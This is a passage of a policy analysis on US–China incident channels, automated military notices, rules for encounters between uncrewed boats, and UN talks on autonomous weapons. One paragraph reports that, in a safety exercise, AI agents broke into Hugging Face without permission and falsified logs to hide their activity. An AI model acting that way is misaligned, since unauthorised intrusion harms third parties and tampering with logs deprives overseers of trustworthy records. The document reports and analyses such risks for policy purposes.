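Neither text defines "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Specialists who spoke to VOA expect different thresholds for a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one when an autonomous AI agent gets into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more notices, and a duty officer who received several a week might treat an important one as routine.

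The two texts also don't name the people at each end. Triolo thinks the channel needs dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions. Economic officials have been in charge so far, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places the New York talks under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. A treasury secretary can reach the president quickly, but he doesn't command the sailors who could explain why a ship fired. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while The Straits Times found no equivalent single office in Washington.

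In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on channels for handling cyber incidents. They designated the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council to speak on a direct line. Written notices could go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries had staffed around the clock since 1988. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link between the centers to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The channel gave the warning a clear recipient but did not get Moscow to admit any interference.

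Governments also cannot report what companies have not told them. Triolo says that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The company itself may not know about an incident right away. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Washington could truthfully have denied knowledge until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own and reported them.

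VOA reports that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. That weakens one of the better ways to prove an accident. A government that offered its adversary a weapon's log would have to show that neither its officers nor its software had altered it.

It is unclear whether the channel covers weapons, and this is the largest gap for crisis communication. Before the summit, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, drawing on Reuters, suggested that notices might include an autonomous system's action that the other side could mistake for an attack. That description would fit Leys's submersible, but neither government has committed in its published wording to reporting such a case.

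### The November exchange

Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

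Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel. According to iDNES.cz's Czech-language report, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump told reporters that he and Xi both favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" but had not discussed definitions.

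United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had confirmed a separate date for the officials' dialogue, 27 November, and that their teams were working out the agenda and participants. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the meeting took place. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen might count as the promised exchange of views, but they did not publicly settle any of the channel's details.

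Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in their talks that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks contains this understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The understanding is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons because it extends to conventional war. Read literally, it still permits nearly every weapon that worries the writers on crises, since people would launch the operation and machines would then choose the targets. A skirmish between two patrols also might not count as "major".

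### A military line and a limit on cyberattacks

Shortly before the September summit, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution published proposals that deal more directly with military incidents. Both belong to an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI that has met since 2019. The Straits Times noted at the time that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

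Jiang wants a separate military hotline for AI incidents. His main concern is automated cyber defence. One country's software could respond to suspicious activity, and the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. Either government could use the hotline to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

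"Still under investigation" may be the most valuable of the three, because a government can truthfully send it before finishing its inquiry. India could have sent it in 2022. Like any claim of accident, the message is weak evidence of innocence, but the other side would learn from it that someone with authority knows about the problem. A duty officer would need standing permission to send it, because waiting for top leaders to approve the wording would make Jiang's line as slow as the existing one. Even a prompt call would be more likely to prevent the second or third round of retaliation than the first, because the automated exchange Jiang describes could move faster than people can intervene.

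Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's strategically important infrastructure or its nuclear command, control and communications, the network that carries warnings to leaders and their orders to nuclear forces. A government that loses part of that network may fear that it will soon be unable to retaliate. She told VOA that news of an incident affecting such systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

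Her rule would prevent some incidents that officials could not explain over a hotline in time. But its effect depends on what counts as initiating an attack. A person might send an AI agent into an ordinary military network, and the agent might move on to a nuclear one without further orders. Jiang's version covers this case better because he would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Both rules would be hard to verify, because investigators may be able to tell from an intruder's code what it did to a network but not whether a person ordered it.

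### CATALINK

A hotline can also fail because the war has destroyed it. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has proposed CATALINK, a communication system for leaders that would keep working when ordinary networks fail. Leaders would send short text messages on simple, dedicated devices, and a network of many small relays would pass each message along whatever radio, satellite or cable links survived. Its designers want the hardware and software to be open to inspection, so that no government has to trust equipment its rival built in secret.

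CATALINK would also connect more than two countries. The nine nuclear-armed states would need 36 separate lines to link every pair (9 × 8 / 2), but only nine terminals on a shared network. A mediator could receive a message at the same time as the adversaries, which might have saved hours in May 2025. Some governments would dislike this, including India, which insists on settling its disputes with Pakistan without third parties. A leader may also find it harder to make a concession when seven other governments can read it.

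Suppose an ordinary hotline has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the first days of a war, and someone with authority answers 40 per cent of the calls that get through. The chance of an answer is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. A network with a 95 per cent chance of surviving would raise it to 38 per cent. An adversary who answered twice as often would raise it to 40 per cent without any new equipment. Both improvements together would raise it to 76 per cent.

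CATALINK is therefore most useful to governments that already want to talk. In Leys's submersible scenario, the American president could use it to warn Beijing that some vessels were still hunting, but he could recall them only if the navy had also fitted each one with a receiver that worked without the lost satellites.

### Notices that machines send

Militaries could also let their systems notify each other automatically. When a weapon fired, a computer at its headquarters would send the other side a coded message giving the time, the place and how the weapon had classified its target. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a partial precedent. Their staff exchange notices of missile launches and other events in agreed formats, which leave little to translate. People still decide what goes into those notices, whereas an automatic system would send its messages without human approval.

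The main saving would come from starting the inquiry earlier. In the worked example of a sunken patrol boat, 45 minutes pass before the warship's government receives the question, and its inquiry takes another 45. If an automatic notice alerted officials on both sides within two minutes, the inquiry would begin at minute 2 instead of minute 45, and the answer would arrive at minute 57 instead of minute 100. At one engagement every two minutes, about 28 engagements would take place before the answer arrived, instead of 50.

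The notice might also calm the fighting before the full answer arrives. If R, the average number of further engagements that each engagement provokes, is 1.2, the fighting grows about sixfold in ten rounds. If a notice lowers R to 0.9 after the first round, the fighting falls to less than half its original rate by the tenth (1.2 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.46). The notice may be one of the few signals of restraint that machines handle well, because software can read a coded field even if it cannot understand a conciliatory letter.

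But a weapon cannot report a mistake that its software has not detected. If the software takes a fishing boat for a warship, the notice will report an attack on a warship. The notice could still help, because the victim knows what the boat was and can see the error. It would also show an adversary where the weapon was and how its software had classified the boat, which militaries would be reluctant to reveal in a war.

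An enemy or a third party might forge notices. Digital signatures make this difficult. The sender signs each message with a secret key, and the recipient checks it with the matching public key. Each message also includes a time and a serial number so that the recipient can detect a replayed one. If the weapon held the secret key, an enemy who captured it might extract the key, as Iran could have tried to do with the Saildrones it seized. Sending every notice through headquarters avoids this risk, but then no notice can go out while the weapon is out of contact.

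A signature proves who sent a notice but doesn't prove that the notice is true. If one side programs its weapons to hold fire for ten minutes whenever the adversary reports an accident, the adversary could attack, report an accident and attack again during the pause, gaining up to five unanswered engagements at the faster pace. Programmers could limit the damage by letting the weapons keep shooting down incoming missiles during the pause and suspending only attacks on launchers and crews. They could also send each notice to an officer instead of to the weapons, but he would need a few minutes to decide whether to believe it.

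## Rules for encounters agreed before a crisis

Two uncrewed patrol boats that meet at sea may have parted, or sunk each other, before either government hears about it. Officers and engineers therefore have to decide beforehand which way each boat should turn and how close is too close, and write the answers into the software. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warn in their 2021 study for CNAS that leaders who use autonomous systems in a crisis bind themselves to actions chosen in advance, and that commanders cannot foresee every situation. Each military has to write such rules anyway, but if rivals write them separately and in secret, neither can know how the two sets will work together.

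Some rules work as long as both sides choose the same one. Two boats approaching head-on will miss each other if both turn right or both turn left, but they can still collide if one turns right and the other left. Neither navy would gain from secretly breaking such an agreement, because its own boat would be in the collision. A rule against aiming weapons at the other side's ships is harder to keep, because the side that breaks it may gain a few seconds in a fight, so it depends on trust, as do the pauses in a military's own software.

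### The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped each other and their aircraft made threatening passes. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers scraped the American destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Washington proposed talks in March 1968 and Moscow accepted in November 1970. The US Navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed an agreement on rules for such encounters in May 1972. It took four years from the first proposal, which is longer than two governments already in a crisis would have.

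Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, summarises what the two navies promised:

- Ships keep well clear of each other under the international collision regulations and do not hinder the other side's formations.
- Ships on surveillance stay far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ships they watch.
- Nobody simulates an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
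- Ships use agreed signals to show what they are doing or are about to do, such as launching aircraft.
- Each navy gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- The navies exchange information about collisions through their attachés and meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

A joint committee also considered fixed minimum distances, but the navies never adopted any. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

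In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations between the two governments were poor in the early 1980s, so general goodwill does not explain the improvement. Lehman was pressing for a much larger fleet to confront the Soviet navy, so he had little reason to flatter it. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of rules for uncrewed craft, likewise credits the agreement with making collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe.

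The agreement did not stop deliberate collisions. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The Americans had entered waters that the Soviet Union claimed, to assert a right of passage that Moscow denied. Rules of seamanship could not settle that legal dispute, but the two governments agreed on a common reading of the law the following year.

The yearly reviews continued after the Soviet Union dissolved, and the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records one in Moscow in July 2018. Their value depends on what crews report. In 2022 the U.S. Navy told its units that they were reporting too few incidents with Russian forces, which weakened the American position at the yearly talks. An uncrewed boat could report every encounter automatically, although its owner might not want to show the recordings to a rival.

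### Agreed radio frequencies, 1989

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1989) in Moscow on 12 June 1989. It sets the radio frequencies crews use to reach each other. A ship calls another ship on 156.8 MHz and an aircraft on 121.5 or 243 MHz. Once in contact, the ship and aircraft switch to 130 or 278 MHz.

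In 1988, the Vincennes called the Iranian airliner on 121.5 and 243 MHz without success. The 1989 agreement required military aircraft to listen on one of these frequencies when they came within sight of each other. It also gave crews set phrases, and Frear (2015) notes that they could use visual signals if the radio failed or they had no common language. A machine could handle most of this easily, since it can monitor several frequencies at once and match a set phrase to a set response.

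Another clause covers interference with command and control networks. A side that detects harmful interference may tell the other. If the other side turns out to be the cause, it must stop the interference promptly. A ceasefire rule against jamming recall orders could build on this clause. The agreement also lets the two sides designate a "Special Caution Area", a region where their forces must keep in contact and may have to follow extra rules.

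Under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures, a government worried by another's unusual troop movements may ask for an explanation, and the other has up to 48 hours to reply. At one engagement every two minutes, 1,440 engagements could take place in that time. The delay is acceptable for the peacetime manoeuvres the procedure was intended for, but it would be too slow to be useful in the fighting described here.

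### The Pacific code of 2014

In April 2014 the navies of the United States, China and other Pacific countries adopted the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). According to Marine Link, it covers safe speeds and distances, the language of radio messages and what to do if a ship becomes disabled. The US and China then signed their own memorandum. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the memorandum reused the 1972 agreement's language against simulated attacks, including those with fire-control radar, which guides weapons to a target.

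After only a year or so of experience, American officers said that such agreements had helped prevent any repeat of two severe encounters with Chinese forces in 2013 and 2014. But in 2018 a Chinese destroyer passed about 40 metres from the American destroyer Decatur in the South China Sea.

Some of the code's limits were clear from the start. gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* pointed out that Beijing and Washington might still disagree about American surveillance off China's coast. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* opposes a US–China version of the 1972 agreement, arguing that most Chinese harassment comes from law-enforcement ships, fishing trawlers and small cargo ships, which rules between navies would not cover. A government could exploit the same gap by giving its uncrewed boats to a coast guard or a contractor.

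### What the rules assume about a captain

The 1972 agreement defines a warship as one with a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline, and the only aircraft it covers are manned. An uncrewed boat does not fit the warship definition, though its owner might call it a naval auxiliary. CUES mentions uncrewed aircraft, but CNAS thinks governments will need new agreements or amendments to cover uncrewed surface ships.

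A wider definition would still leave wording that only a person can apply. A captain who reads "well clear" considers the weather, the size of the other ship and how its crew has behaved that morning. A program needs a number, or at least a procedure for working one out:

| Rule in the 1972 agreement | What a program would need |
|---|---|
| Remain well clear | A minimum distance for each speed and sea state |
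| Do not embarrass or endanger a ship under surveillance | A distance, and a ban on crossing close ahead |
| Do not simulate attacks | A list of gun positions and radar settings that count as an attack |
| Pilots use "the greatest caution and prudence" | Limits on height, speed and direction of approach |

Writing the numbers down would expose disagreements that vague wording now hides. One navy might want a minimum distance of 500 metres and the other five kilometres. A navy with many small boats could also use a large minimum to close a strait.

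### An agreement for autonomous craft

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Governments would agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near other forces. They also suggested marking such craft so that others can recognise them, and declaring some areas off limits.

A mark showing that a boat has no crew would help a captain interpret its behavior. He would not take its silence for defiance, and he might be slower to read a sudden turn as a decision by its government. But he might also feel freer to ram it, because nobody is on board.

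An off-limits area avoids most of these questions by keeping the machines away. It is easier to check than most rules because one captured boat proves that somebody broke it. The boat may not show who did, however, as CNAS notes that several countries may own the same model. Choosing the area is difficult because a ban would help two governments most in waters that they both claim, and accepting one there could look like giving up part of the claim.

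CNAS also proposes a signal that a machine is out of control. A ship that cannot steer already shows two red lights, one above the other. An uncrewed boat that had lost its link or its steering could transmit an equivalent code. A warning sent before a collision is more convincing than a claim of accident made afterwards, because it gives the other crew a chance to get out of the way. But an attacker could send the same code to get close, so a prudent captain who received it would move away.

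### Two boats meet

Suppose two uncrewed patrol boats from rival navies approach each other head-on, each at ten metres a second, or about 19 knots. Their radars detect each other at 12 kilometres. Both navies have accepted these invented rules:

- On detecting another vessel, a boat broadcasts its nationality, its course and the fact that it is uncrewed, and locks its gun in the stowed position.
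- At six kilometres, it turns 20 degrees to the right.
- It returns to its original heading once the other vessel is six kilometres away again.
- It fires only if two different sensors show that the other vessel has fired at it.

| Time since detection | Distance apart | What each boat does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 km | Broadcasts and locks its gun |
| 5 minutes | 6 km | Turns right |
| Just under 10 minutes | 2.1 km | Passes the other boat at the closest point |
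| Just over 14 minutes | 6 km | Returns to its original heading and reports to headquarters |

The closest distance is about 2.1 km (6 km × sin 20°), because both boats turn by the same angle and so, relative to each boat, the other approaches along a line tilted by 20 degrees. The encounter takes less than 15 minutes, a fraction of the reply time in the earlier worked example.

If one boat follows the rule and the other keeps straight on, the line tilts by only about 10 degrees and they pass roughly a kilometre apart, so one navy can prevent this collision by itself. If one boat turns right and the other turns left, they collide about five minutes later, even though both were trying to keep clear.

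The rule about firing addresses Altmann and Sauer's worry about a glint of sunlight, which might fool a camera but would not also produce the sound of a shot. The rule also puts the boat at risk. If the other vessel deliberately turns towards it, the boat can turn away, transmit a warning and call its headquarters, but it may not shoot. It may therefore be rammed or captured, in which case its owner would lose a machine but no crew.

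### Rules that one side can adopt alone

The Center for a New American Security assessed several options for rules for encounters in a tabletop exercise, in which participants talked through their decisions in a hypothetical crisis. The study recommends that the United States first declare rules for its own uncrewed craft, without waiting for China. Nine other countries that have accepted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, including Japan, Australia and the Philippines, could make similar announcements. The United States would then seek a minimal agreement with China through the two militaries' existing talks on maritime safety.

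A fuller agreement could come later. Under it, each side would provide radio frequencies for reaching its uncrewed craft and avoid blinding the sensors the other's craft use to navigate. Neither would put nuclear weapons on an uncrewed ship, aircraft or submersible.

A government has a strong reason to adopt rules before other countries do when those rules protect the boats that follow them. A boat that broadcasts its course is less likely to be in a collision, whatever the other navy does. The case for restraint is weaker because a navy that promises never to fire first gives up an advantage in battle. CNAS would therefore let a government suspend its declaration at any time. Announcing rules early might also influence those that other countries adopt later.

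### How a rival could exploit predictable boats

A rival who knows that a boat always turns right at six kilometres can force it off course. In the example, each meeting with a vessel that holds its course leaves the boat about two kilometres to one side of its original track. Five in a row would move it ten kilometres, perhaps out of the strait it was meant to watch. CNAS also mentions that an adversary may provoke an uncrewed craft just to see how its programming responds.

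Programmers can reduce the first problem by having the boat return to its original track after each encounter and call for a crewed ship after the second encounter. They can also publish how it steers and signals while keeping secret how it identifies targets. Crews already accept a similar risk, because every captain knows the collision regulations and an aggressive captain can force a careful one to give way. The risk is greater for machines, since a rival who finds a trick that works on one boat can probably use it on the whole fleet.

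### Checking behaviour instead of code

CNAS suggests writing rules about things that others can observe, such as a craft's position, speed, lights, markings and broadcasts, because no inspector can confirm what software a boat will run tomorrow. Its list of things that are hard to verify includes whether a craft is autonomous or under remote control, and what it will do in an emergency. A mark meaning "uncrewed" is therefore much easier to check than one meaning "autonomous".

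A navy can gain a fair amount of confidence in a rival's boats by watching them. If the boats broke the rules in 1 per cent of encounters, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 encounters would be only about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 300 clean encounters, the navy could reasonably believe that the violation rate was below 1 per cent. But the count must restart whenever the rival loads new software and, as with pauses, peacetime behaviour is only weak evidence of behaviour in a crisis.

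China may object even to modest checks. According to CNAS, Chinese officials tend to think that verification favours the stronger side. They usually think trust must come before verification, whereas Western governments hope verification will create trust. They also prefer multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones, which is a reason to begin with a body like the naval symposium that produced CUES.

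### When the shooting starts

CNAS expects limits on lethal autonomy to collapse in a large war. Rules also do little to restrain a government that means to break them. In March 2023 a Russian fighter harassed and then hit an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. CNAS doubts that any confidence-building measure would have prevented this.

Agreements may limit the damage even when they are broken. India and China had agreed to restrict military forces along their disputed border. Their soldiers fought there anyway in 2020, and some died, but they used fists and clubs instead of guns. CNAS thinks the agreements may have kept the number of deaths down. Some Indian observers say both sides have since violated the agreements regularly, so they may not have the same effect next time.

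The strongest reply is that rules for encounters are meant for the weeks before a war, when patrols meet often and neither government has decided to fight. The right to suspend the rules could cause trouble in those same weeks, because a government that announces a suspension tells its adversary that its boats may soon behave differently. An announcement is fairer than a secret change of software, but the adversary could take it as preparation for an attack, and George advised leaders to avoid giving that impression. A required notice period of, say, 72 hours would give diplomats time to ask why, though a government that expected an attack sooner would probably ignore it.

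According to CNAS, leaders might also drop the rules in a severe crisis because they want to use uncrewed craft without restrictions. These craft give them a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, a way to act forcefully without risking lives.

### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

In February 2023 the United States published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing governments say that militaries should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, which would help with recall. The declaration covers each military's own practices and has no rules for what two rivals' machines should do when they meet.

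The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of experts adopted a report containing a set of elements for an international instrument, "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

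The treaty's review conference met in Geneva that November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Some delegations would not even accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

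Early on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had voted for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Brazil's ambassador complained, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

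The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons governments can prohibit under the laws of war and which they can only regulate. Those laws mainly protect civilians and limit suffering. A treaty based on them might ban weapons that target people, as the Red Cross wants, and still allow uncrewed boats, including Leys's submersibles, that attack only warships. It probably wouldn't settle which way two boats should turn when they meet. Navies worked out both the 1972 agreement and the 2014 code in their own talks, so they could agree on that before 2028.
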